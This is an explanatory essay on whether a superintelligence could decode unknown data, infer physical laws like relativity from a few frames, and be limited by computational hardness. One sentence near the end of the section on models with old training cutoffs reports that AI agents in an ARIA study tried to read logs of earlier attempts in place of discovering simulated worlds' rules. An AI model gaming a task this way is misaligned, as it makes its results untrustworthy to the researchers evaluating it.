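Some of this work can be done without a person looking at the message or knowing anything about the sender. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) try to recover a message's dimensions from its bits alone. They tested the method on the Arecibo message, a picture of 23 by 73 pixels that astronomers sent into space in 1974 as a string of 1,679 bits.

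The program arranges the string at each possible width and estimates how complex the resulting picture is. To do this, it cuts the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and looks each one up in a precomputed table of how often very small programs produce it. A patch that many of these programs produce counts as simple. The estimated complexity is high at the wrong widths, because the rows don't line up and the picture looks close to random, and it drops sharply at the right width.

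This approximates Solomonoff's preference for short programs and can run on an ordinary computer. The correct width ranked first for four of six test images and in the top three for all six. It also had the lowest complexity for about 80% of 102 photographs and drawings from a standard collection. One picture of 500 by 500 pixels scored slightly better at the wrong width, where it looked like a mirror image. That result is close to anonymousaisafety's objection to smoothness tests, although the correct version came second.

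Noise is a bigger problem than some reports suggest. At the Arecibo message's original size, its width no longer stood out once noise had changed more than about 1.5% of the bits. Hutson (2023), in *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, says the width stood out even after a quarter of the bits had been flipped, but Zenil and colleagues achieved this kind of robustness by first enlarging the picture sixfold in each direction, so that every pixel became 36. A receiver who doesn't know the width can't do this, because enlarging the picture requires knowing which pixels lie above one another.

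Zenil and colleagues describe their method as independent of prior knowledge, which is true only in a narrow sense. The program needs no information about DNA, telescopes or prime numbers. But it does assume that the message is compressible, that its parts fill a regular grid and that the sender isn't trying to deceive anyone, and its table of small programs depends on which machine is chosen. These assumptions are broad, though, and with them the program finds the picture's width in seconds. As Hutson points out, someone would still have to decide whether a shape in the picture was a body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

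### AI models and unknown programs

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of AI models on unknown data formats. The closest tests use compiled programs, which are also binary files but follow documented rules. In *CrackMeBench*, David (2026) gave AI agents small programs without the source code and asked them to find an input that each program would accept. On the harder half of the newly generated tasks, the three models solved five, two and one out of six when allowed three attempts. On eight public puzzles, they solved three, two and one.

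These agents could run the program to check whether it accepted their answer, which the recipient of a single file can't do. *REBENCH* (2026) found that language models had difficulty with the related task of recovering the names and types of variables that a compiler had stripped out. When a name is absent from the compiled file, a model has to guess it from what programmers usually write. Both benchmarks appeared in spring 2026, before the models that did best on old ciphers.

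### The ciphers solved in 2026

In 1653, the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart ended a book with two lines of 32 numbers each. People had tried without success to decipher them since at least 1899. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model deciphered them in 44 minutes without human intervention.

The model connected the numbers to the 32 short paragraphs just before them and to Urquhart's emphasis on the number 32. Each number picks out a word in the corresponding paragraph, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. Earlier solvers had mostly looked for a cipher alphabet outside the text.

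This solution is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The first letters of English words carry about four bits each, while readable English carries only one or two bits per letter. The chance that a wrong rule would produce 64 letters of coherent verse is therefore far less than one in 10^30. Using the pages of another book, the model also solved all but nine letters of a longer cipher by Urquhart, which has 285 numbers. That solution is somewhat less tidy, since 44 numbers are off by one to three words and the page count shifts by one partway through.

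Jaff told the model to avoid the hardest puzzles, such as the unsolved part of the Kryptos sculpture at the CIA, and it chose this one after looking at several. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such a model would solve an arbitrary cipher. Jaff credits persistence more than any extraordinary code-breaking.

A month later, an engineer, Carter Church, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of an encrypted 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's marshals. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the model decoded it in six hours. *217 ఏళ్ల ఆర్మీ రహస్య పత్రం గుట్టు విప్పిన ఏఐ*, in the Telugu newspaper Sakshi, explains more of the method. The letter has about 1,300 characters drawn from 155 different signs, and a historian had worked out the meaning of 33 of them. The model matched the handwriting to a partial code table, then found the rest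 with simulated annealing, which changes one guess at a time and usually keeps the change if the text becomes more like French. It occasionally keeps a worse guess so that the search doesn't get stuck.

If each of the 122 remaining signs stood for one of 25 letters, there would be about 10^170 possible keys. That is too many to test one by one, but the search was feasible because a partly correct key produces some plausible French.

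Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved historical ciphers, told reporters in October that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* also reports his view that the rest remain unsolved because there is less relevant data to help the AI. That supports the case for prior knowledge, but the knowledge is broad. A model that had read a lot of history and French could solve a cipher whose key it had never seen.

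### Scripts without a known language

Less of that knowledge applies to undeciphered scripts. Linear A, the writing of Bronze Age Crete, shares about 60 signs with Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952. Ventris and the classicist Alice Kober had used statistics to find grammatical patterns in Linear B, and its language turned out to be Greek. The shared signs let scholars guess how much of Linear A sounded, but they don't know what language it records.

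In June 2026, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* reported that an amateur linguist, Tom Di Mino, believed Linear A recorded an extinct Semitic language. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Mint's *Cracking the code* says that Di Mino began with a guess about one word in a prayer, then used AI-written programs to test it across the surviving texts. He assigned values to 40 signs and compiled a dictionary of 408 words.

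According to Al-Ittihad's *هل يستطيع الذكاء الاصطناعي فك رموز اللغات القديمة؟*, the surviving texts contain at most about 7,500 signs, so few that almost any hypothesis could find support by chance. Urquhart's rule can be stated in one sentence and produces 64 letters without anyone choosing them. A dictionary of 408 words requires hundreds of separate choices. If each meaning were chosen from 1,000 candidates, those choices would add up to about 4,000 bits of freedom. The proposal might still be right, but it needs a kind of confirmation that the cipher solutions didn't, such as correct predictions about tablets that Di Mino had not used.

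The Indus script, from Bronze Age South Asia, is even harder to decipher. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) counts 419 signs on 2,290 objects, and the longest text has 17 signs. The script has no bilingual inscription and no accepted descendant. The paper notes that machine-learning methods have worked on Linear B and on Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic script, but both had known relatives.

Scholars disagree about whether the Indus signs are even writing. Some have argued that they are because their statistics resemble those of language. *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026) shows that an explicitly non-linguistic system can meet the same statistical criteria, so meeting them doesn't prove that a language is present. More computing power wouldn't remove this ambiguity. A superintelligence might notice patterns that others have missed, but if several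 readings fit 17 signs equally well, it would need another inscription to choose between them.

### Recognition, statistics and search

Solvers in all these cases combined three activities. They recognised things they already knew, measured regularities in the data and searched through possibilities:

| Message | Recognition | Statistics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,095 numbers | Floating-point format | Eight-byte blocks | Formulas linking numbers to earlier ones |
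| Bismuth file | Crystal, camera pattern, stock photograph | Similar neighbouring pixels, frequent pairs of groups | Image widths and ways of reading the bits |
| Heller's message | Binary counting, primes, the wavelength | Little needed | Six possible widths |
| A Sign in Space | Amino acid diagrams | Comparison with earlier transmissions | A year of transformations and simulations |
| Urquhart's couplet | The book as the key | Little needed | A few possible rules |
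| Letter of 1809 | Partial code table | Patterns of French spelling | Simulated annealing over keys |

None of the successful solvers is known to have tried every possibility in turn, so anonymousaisafety was right about brute force. Recognition was also important in every case, but the solvers didn't stop when a file matched no format they knew. Mateon1 is the clearest example, because the transmission format was new and a crude attempt at a picture was enough to make progress. The letter of 1809 is similar, since the code table covered only part of the key.

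Results with data from a truly alien source are harder to predict. Floating-point numbers, parity bits and camera colour patterns are human conventions, and people who have seen a picture of bismuth can recognise it. A commenter on a 2012 challenge in ACM Queue called the reliance on human conventions a fundamental flaw, since aliens might have entirely different hardware and software. Poul-Henning Kamp replied that binary computers weren't a bad assumption, because they had outcompeted every other kind on Earth. Solvers of a related puzzle there worked out an unknown processor's instruction set within days, but people had designed that processor too.

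One commenter on the unsolved LessWrong challenge suggested how to make a more convincing alien file. The senders might rely on senses other than sight, count in threes or fours, and have no use for rectangular, three-colour pictures. The commenter still thought each layer of the message should contain some recognisable regularity. Even an accidental transmission would probably use a standard format, and engineers anywhere would want headers, blocks and checks that make faults easier to find. This is plausible for anything that must survive a noisy channel, but it doesn't apply to a compressed or encrypted file once the headers, blocks and checks are removed.

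Mateon1 suggested an easier improvement, which was to record a phone's motion sensor while someone carries it around a house. The recording would contain real noise and real physics, and a solver couldn't find the original with an image search. But human-made files are already the right test of how well an AI could break into human computers or read human records. Alien data matter for Yudkowsky's more ambitious claim that a mind could infer the laws behind a few raw observations.

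## Can physical laws be found from very little data?

Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. In 2023, a computational physicist writing as titotal examined this claim and concluded that it was wrong or at least misleading. Unlike the decoding contests, titotal's investigation assumes that the system has already worked out the file format and can see the pictures.

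titotal reads the passage as a claim about probability. After three frames, Newtonian gravity would be near the top of the system's list, and after one frame of the apple and one of the grass, general relativity would already be fairly likely. That goes further than having relativity under consideration. titotal's defence is that writing down the equations is worth nothing unless the evidence singles them out, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce them.

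### What the frames show

titotal agrees that the first pictures would teach the system a great deal. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, marks near the middle of the red patch move further than marks near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions explains all of this, and a superintelligence could plausibly think of it.

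The acceleration would be easy to see by the third frame. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second and one pixel covers one millimetre of the scene. A falling apple then moves about 11 pixels further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. But three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. A fourth frame provides the first test, and a few more frames largely settle the question. titotal argues that the returns then fall quickly, and that the system learns almost nothing new from frame 2,001.

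Similarly, the system could not determine the weight or stiffness of a blade of grass from the picture. It could model the blades as thin sheets under a downward pull and get roughly the right shapes. But a blade's curve depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a heavy, stiff blade can look exactly like a light, flexible one.

### Other explanations of the fall

In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but the video doesn't show this. A webcam could not detect any change in the distance between two apples falling side by side. titotal calculates that two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10^-12 newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The essay gives an acceleration that is ten times too small, but at the correct acceleration each apple would still move only about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds,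 roughly the width of ten atoms.

Someone who has only the video can explain the apple's fall in several ways besides Newton's. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, an invisible property like electric charge might be responsible, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the frame. titotal expects a preference for simple explanations to count heavily against Newton's.

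The spaceship example is awkward for the sceptics, because Einstein started from much the same idea. Someone in a small closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. A system that listed both possibilities would have reached one of the central ideas of general relativity, but it would still be far from equations that relate mass to the curvature of space and time.

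### How large the relativistic effect is

At a distance r from the centre of a mass M, relativistic corrections to gravity are of the order of GM/(rc²), where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is about 7 × 10^-10, or 7 parts in 10 billion. Over a fall of one metre, that comes to 0.7 nanometres. The table compares it with other effects on a 0.1-kilogram apple:

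| Effect | Shift over a one-metre fall | Compared with a one-millimetre pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Air resistance | About 3 millimetres | 3 times larger |
| Gravity getting stronger closer to the Earth | 52 nanometres | 19,000 times smaller |
| Relativistic correction | 0.7 nanometres | 1.4 million times smaller |
| Part of the correction that a different strength of gravity can't imitate | About 2 × 10^-7 nanometres | About 5 trillion times smaller |

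Averaging over many pixels helps, but not nearly enough. The apple covers about 3,000 pixels, and if their errors were independent, averaging would locate it about 55 times more precisely than a single pixel does. That would still be more than 20,000 times too coarse. In principle, averaging two trillion independent measurements would be enough, but averaging doesn't remove the error from a steady disturbance like air resistance.

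The last row is the strongest evidence against the claim. A correction that changes every fall by 7 parts in 10 billion can't be distinguished from a slightly different strength of gravity, and the system isn't given the right strength beforehand. Once the strength is adjusted to fit, the remaining effect is about the square of the ratio of the apple's speed to the speed of light, which shifts the apple by less than the width of a proton.

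Constant acceleration, Newton's law and general relativity therefore predict the same pixels, so the video can't make the more complicated laws more likely relative to constant acceleration. If Newton's theory took 200 bits more to state than constant acceleration, it would remain 2^200 times less likely however many apples fell in front of the camera. Newton's theory can make up for the extra 200 bits by also explaining observations that aren't in the video, such as the Moon's orbit.

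Astronomers had to look elsewhere for evidence that could distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory can account for, according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), though titotal gives 38. The other classic test was the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun.

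### Evidence in the rest of the picture

Readers of titotal's essay replied that it should have considered all the data in a frame, not just the apple's height. If a frame has 720 rows of pixels, the apple's height in three frames amounts to fewer than 30 bits, too few to single out a complicated law. But one uncompressed colour frame of 1280 by 720 pixels contains 22 million bits. One reader guessed that a program could express general relativity or a theory of particle physics in less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. If even one bit in 2,700 carried independent information about the laws, a single frame would be enough.

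This is a good argument against the claim that the file is too small, but it doesn't show that the bits contain information about physics. titotal compares the file to a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which has an enormous number of pixels but almost no information.

A better reply is to point out where the information might be. Shading and highlights reveal the direction and apparent size of the light source. Water droplets on the apple bend light, and the lens bends red, green and blue by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes. The system might use these clues to work out how light behaves and arrive at Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. It might then notice that the equations imply a fixed speed of light and go on to special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, which general relativity extends to gravity.

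An ordinary camera makes the early steps very difficult. It records only three numbers per pixel, and infinitely many mixtures of wavelengths produce the same three numbers, so the system can't recover the spectrum that might have hinted at quantum theory. It also can't easily find the speed of light. Light crosses a one-metre scene in about 3 nanoseconds, while each frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, roughly 10 million times longer, so the pictures look practically the same as they would if light travelled infinitely fast. A spectrograph or an extremely fast camera would change this, but both are much better instruments than a webcam.

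The most ambitious reply starts from the existence of the apple. In classical physics, electrons would spiral into their nuclei and solid matter would collapse, so a solid apple is evidence for something like quantum mechanics. If gravity is carried by a massless particle with spin 2, it has to behave like general relativity when it is weak. A mind that had already arrived at quantum field theory might therefore find Einstein's gravity more natural than Newton's. It might also find Einstein's theory simpler, since its equations are compact in the mathematics of curved spaces, and Newton's theory may seem simple partly because people learn it first.

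This could be right about what an ideal reasoner would eventually conclude. But the reasoner would have to know that the red patch is a solid object made of atoms, in a world that obeys one set of laws throughout. titotal had deliberately chosen pictures that break this assumption. Both pictures in the essay were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Readers answered that somebody in a world with real apples must have written the software. That is true, but the system would then have to infer the physics of the programmer's world from the habits of computer artists.

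### From laws to pixels

The comparison between a kilobyte of laws and megabytes of pixels also leaves out the information needed to get from the laws to the picture. In Solomonoff induction, a program that starts from fundamental physics must also specify a planet, a tree, a camera, the camera's position and the way it turns light into numbers. These connecting rules may be far longer than the laws. Since Solomonoff's prior depends on a program's total length, a program with clumsier laws but simpler connecting rules can be more probable.

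Suppose the connecting rules take one megabyte, or eight million bits, as one optimistic reader proposed. The rival program simply draws a textured red patch that accelerates down the screen. Both programs have to describe the apple's spots, so the physical one is longer by roughly the eight million bits of connecting rules. To match the rival's total, it has to save that many more bits by predicting the pixels better. That is about an eighth of the 66 million bits in three raw frames, and much of that data is camera noise that no law of physics predicts. Mateon1's best method for compressing the bismuth picture had no model of a crystal or of light, which suggests how hard it is to save that much with one scene.

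More data would change the result. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so the physical program would need to save only 74 bits per frame. But the video would have to be varied, with rain, shadows, fires and moving animals, because an hour of falling apples would be mostly repetitive.

titotal therefore makes a strong case that three frames wouldn't give relativity a high probability. The weaker claim, that a sufficiently powerful mind would at least have relativity on its list, is much harder to refute, but it depends on how much mathematics the mind has explored beforehand and hardly at all on the apple. titotal also says that no real AI would be so short of data. Any system trained on human writing would already know general relativity, so the practical question is whether a machine can find laws that nobody has told it.

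### Programs that recovered known laws

Machines have been recovering physical laws from data since at least 2009, when researchers at Cornell University gave a program data from a swinging pendulum and it learned laws including Newton's second law of motion, according to Science Focus. In 2018, Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark at MIT built the AI Physicist, which observed objects moving and bouncing through simulated worlds, worked out the laws of each world and combined some of them into more general theories. Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu then generated data from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics textbook, and their next system recovered all 100, according to the Deccan Herald.

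These programs received measurements of quantities that people had already found useful. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University tried to do without such measurements by training neural networks on raw video. The networks had to compress the frames into only the numbers needed to predict the next one. For a double pendulum, which has four such numbers (two angles and two speeds), the method estimated 4.7. Two of the variables it found roughly matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers couldn't say what the other two meant, and the system didn't find a law that a physicist could read.

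*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete attempt, in which a program derived both laws and the concepts needed to state them. The program analysed 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, to which the researchers had added measurement errors. It started with only positions, distances, spring lengths and time. In each of up to 1,200 trials, it chose an experiment and a few concepts and looked for combinations that stayed constant or equalled zero. Combinations that looked useful became new concepts for later trials. On average, the program ended with about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and the conservation of energy.

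The program found energy in stages. It first found that the sum of the balls' kinetic energies stayed constant in collisions. This rule failed when a spring was present, so the program searched for a simple extra term that would restore it, and found the energy stored in the spring. It later added terms for gravity in the same way. Adding one term to an old law takes a far smaller search than finding the complete law from scratch. Solomonoff had expected this benefit from reusing earlier solutions.

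The program also found two ways to define mass, from how far a ball stretches a hanging spring (gravitational mass) and from how fast the ball oscillates on a spring (inertial mass). The two always gave the same value, so the program kept only one. Einstein took this equality as a sign that gravity and acceleration were connected, so a sensible rule for removing duplicates can discard a clue.

Fang and colleagues gave the program a lot of structure, although they describe it as having no prior physical knowledge. They divided the world into balls, springs and planes, told the program where each one was, and allowed it to add, multiply, divide and differentiate. They also gave it simple equation templates to try first and experiments that isolated one effect at a time. The program still made its discoveries when some experiments were removed at random, which suggests that the researchers hadn't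 tuned the set to produce one particular answer.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model has plenty of data but very little built-in physics. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on 10 million sequences containing 20 billion tokens, mostly coordinates. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

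Newton's mechanics uses the same few quantities to predict orbits and to answer many other questions. The researchers therefore trained the model a little further on new tasks to see how it generalised. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have treated two situations alike when their masses, relative positions and relative velocities were alike. Instead, in 100 small artificial tasks, it often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for nearly identical ones.

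They then asked it to predict the force on each planet and had another program look for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's formula is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems the search produced five different formulas, full of nested sines and cosines, and three of them didn't include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of task-specific heuristics.

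The force test may be harsher than it looks, because the planets' masses may have been nearly undetectable in the transformer's data. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, for the same reason that light and heavy apples fall together. The mass does affect how far the star moves, but the transformer received each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 steps, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and a planet like Jupiter moves its star by only about a third of a step. The comparison model received the masses directly. This could explain some of the errors, but not the formulas that leave out distance, which was clear in the transformer's data.

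*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the cause of the failure as an open question and looks for it in the transformer's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a learning method prefers when several fit the data. One plausible cause is that the task didn't require the model to learn a force. An undisturbed planet orbits its star in an ellipse, and a model given hundreds of earlier positions can continue the ellipse without having learned what causes it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler did much the same before Newton. The ellipse is an excellent heuristic for predicting such an orbit, but not for answering questions that depend on the force.

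Another group, Lemos and colleagues, had recovered Newton's law of gravitation in 2023 from 30 years of data on the real solar system, along with the masses of the planets. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, as well as the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Across these systems, the amount of help varies a great deal:

| System | What its designers supplied | What it found |
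|---|---|---|
| AI Physicist | Positions over time, a preference for short formulas and round numbers | Laws of motion in each simulated world |
| Udrescu and Tegmark's system | The relevant variables and their units, strategies suited to typical physics formulas | 100 textbook formulas |
| Columbia's video system | Raw video, the assumption that a few numbers determine the next frame | Roughly the number of variables |
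| AI-Newton | Object types, coordinates, allowed operations, templates, 46 experiments | Concepts and laws of mechanics |
| Orbit transformer | Rounded coordinates, a general-purpose architecture | Accurate orbits, no consistent force law |
| Lemos and colleagues' network | Two of Newton's laws, symmetries of space | Newton's law of gravitation and the masses |

The systems that produced readable laws all had substantial help with what to measure or what form a law should take, and none worked from only a few observations. However, they are small, specialised programs, and a superintelligence would have much better priors of its own. Frontier language models already have some of those priors, but nobody can test whether they would discover Newton's law, because their training data describes it thousands of times.

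### Models that have never read about relativity

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a way around this problem. Researchers would train a language model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They would have to train a new model because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it, especially when its connection to the question is indirect.

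Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of old text and used it to build a system called Machina Mirabilis. He gave the system extra training in physics and rewarded it for explaining why nineteenth-century theories failed to account for certain observations, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version. That reward was a substantial hint, since physicists in 1900 had to decide for themselves which anomalies justified overturning a theory.

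张 (2026) reports the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. When shown the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, but it didn't arrive at general relativity. It mostly imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

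A somewhat larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured how well it predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Talkie could also write some correct Python programs after seeing a few examples, although it had never read about digital computers. This is some evidence that general knowledge can carry over to an unfamiliar subject.

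The writer Robin Sloan asked Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to the logic of George Boole, a connection that Claude Shannon made famous in the late 1930s. Talkie's answer was no. Sloan didn't consider this a fair test, because nobody had trained Talkie to reason at length and check its own ideas, as current models do.

Keeping later knowledge out of these models is surprisingly hard. The standard model's training data included some texts from after 1900, according to Hla's description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. 张 reports that Talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly because archives contain wrong dates and scanning errors. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) needs an average of 1.24 bits to encode each byte of text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text. Such averages show that a model predicts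 later text less well, but a few leaked sentences about curved space would barely change them.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests also using artificial worlds with hidden laws that can't be found in any archive. The answers can still leak, however. When the British research agency ARIA (2026) asked AI agents to discover the rules of simulated worlds, some of them tried to read the logs of earlier attempts before trying to work out the rules themselves, as anonymousaisafety would have predicted.

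The failures so far are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. GPT-1900 is a small model trained on little text, and in the spring of 2026 Talkie's developers were still aiming for the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. The Decoder reports their estimate that historical texts could eventually supply more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model comparable to GPT-3.5. Unless researchers find a way for models to learn much more from each text, a model with a 1911 cutoff will remain well behind current ones.

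According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects the failure to last for a different reason. A model usually learns by reducing its errors, but Newton's theory had hardly any errors left to reduce. Astronomers had attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, and Zahavy thinks a system built to fit the data would have done the same. He grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not that it could come up with those assumptions, which Einstein found by imagining what a falling person would feel.

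The same history also partly supports Yudkowsky. Einstein developed general relativity before anyone had measured the bending of starlight, largely by asking which theory of gravity could be consistent with the rest of physics. He needed few new observations, but he built on a great deal of existing physics, including Maxwell's equations and precise tests showing that different materials fall at the same rate. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have read about these too. If it succeeded, it would have reasoned remarkably well from prior knowledge rather than discovered the theory from three frames.

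More than one theory may also be consistent with known physics. After the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 failed to detect the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Einstein's special relativity later explained the same result without that proposal. A system in 1905 would have had to choose between the two theories largely by their simplicity.

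Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory, is in a similar state today. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal reproduces the known formula for black hole entropy and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, and other physicists' reactions were mixed. The model had the whole physics literature to draw on, so a lack of prior knowledge wasn't the obstacle. But as Science 2.0 points out, people had already produced several candidate theories, and existing observations can't determine which, if any, is right. More reasoning may still rule out inconsistent candidates, but choosing among the rest will require new measurements.

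## Does computational hardness limit a superintelligence?

New measurements don't help when the data already determine the answer and the difficulty is computing it. In the 2022 discussion, anonymousaisafety argued that even a superintelligence could do only what is efficiently computable. Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and its theorems seem to show how tight this limit is.

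### P, NP and NP-hardness

A courier with 10 stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. With 25 stops there are about 1.6 × 10^25. Comparing every route soon becomes impossible, but anyone can add up the length of one proposed route.

Complexity theorists turn such tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a route shorter than 200 kilometres. P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time (within a fixed power of the input size), even on the worst inputs. NP is the class of questions whose yes answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The courier's question is in NP because a short enough route proves that the answer is yes. (If the answer is no, there may be no short proof.)

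Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether NP contains anything outside P. Problems that look hard sometimes turn out to be in P. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, for which three computer scientists in India found a polynomial-time algorithm in 2002.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. One rule might be that switches 4, 7 and 9 can't all be off. Many other problems can be translated into this form. In a school timetable, one switch could stand for "chemistry meets at nine" and another for "physics meets at nine", with a rule that they can't both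 be on.

### Why hardness might bind any mind

Most complexity theorists think P and NP are different. If so, no program can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time, however intelligent its author. Scheduling, routing and packing are NP-hard in their general forms.

Reasoning from evidence is NP-hard too. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved this for calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved it for estimating those probabilities to within a guaranteed margin. A mind that always updated correctly on its evidence, like the Bayesian superintelligence in *That Alien Message*, would therefore be infeasible in general. Any real mind would have to use heuristics and accept answers that are good but not optimal.

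Faster hardware wouldn't help much. If the running time doubles with each additional switch, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time.

The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, where the team's intelligence is 1. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Naam thought the real difficulty might grow exponentially, as it does in some versions of protein folding, and concluded that a runaway increase in intelligence was very unlikely.

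### Gwern's replies

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument as a series of premises and disputes almost all of them. The argument holds that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. It also holds that doing so brings only slightly larger rewards, which never add up to much.

NP-hardness describes the worst-case inputs, which people seldom encounter. Programs called SAT solvers look for settings of on/off switches that satisfy a list of rules. They routinely handle enormous lists by finding contradictions early, which eliminates vast numbers of settings at once. Gwern cites a planning problem with 1.12 million switches and 108 million rules that one such program solved, although there were far too many possible settings (2^1,120,000) to try them all.

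An agent can also settle for an approximate answer, which is often almost as good as the best one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a possible saving of less than 0.01%. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

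Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one works a million times faster. Gwern argues that this lets the faster agent solve much larger problems. That is true under Naam's square law, where a millionfold advantage allows inputs 1,000 times larger, but much less true of exponential problems, where it adds only the 20 extra switches. Gwern's better reply is that Naam's model holds computing power fixed, whereas a capable AI could acquire more. The AI also wouldn't have to accept a less intelligent successor, since it could copy itself.

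An agent can avoid some obstacles by changing the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors to compensate for having worse vision than a human driver.

Finally, small advantages can have large effects. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a great deal from removing the last 1–2% of waste in its routes. Gwern also calculates from chess ratings that a 2016 program would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

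Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who argues that P ≠ NP would probably limit human brains as much as computers, so robots would only need better heuristics than evolution gave us to defeat humanity. This seems right, and it's enough to refute the general argument that hardness must keep AI close to human ability, but it doesn't show that every hard problem has a good heuristic.

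### Problems that stay hard in practice

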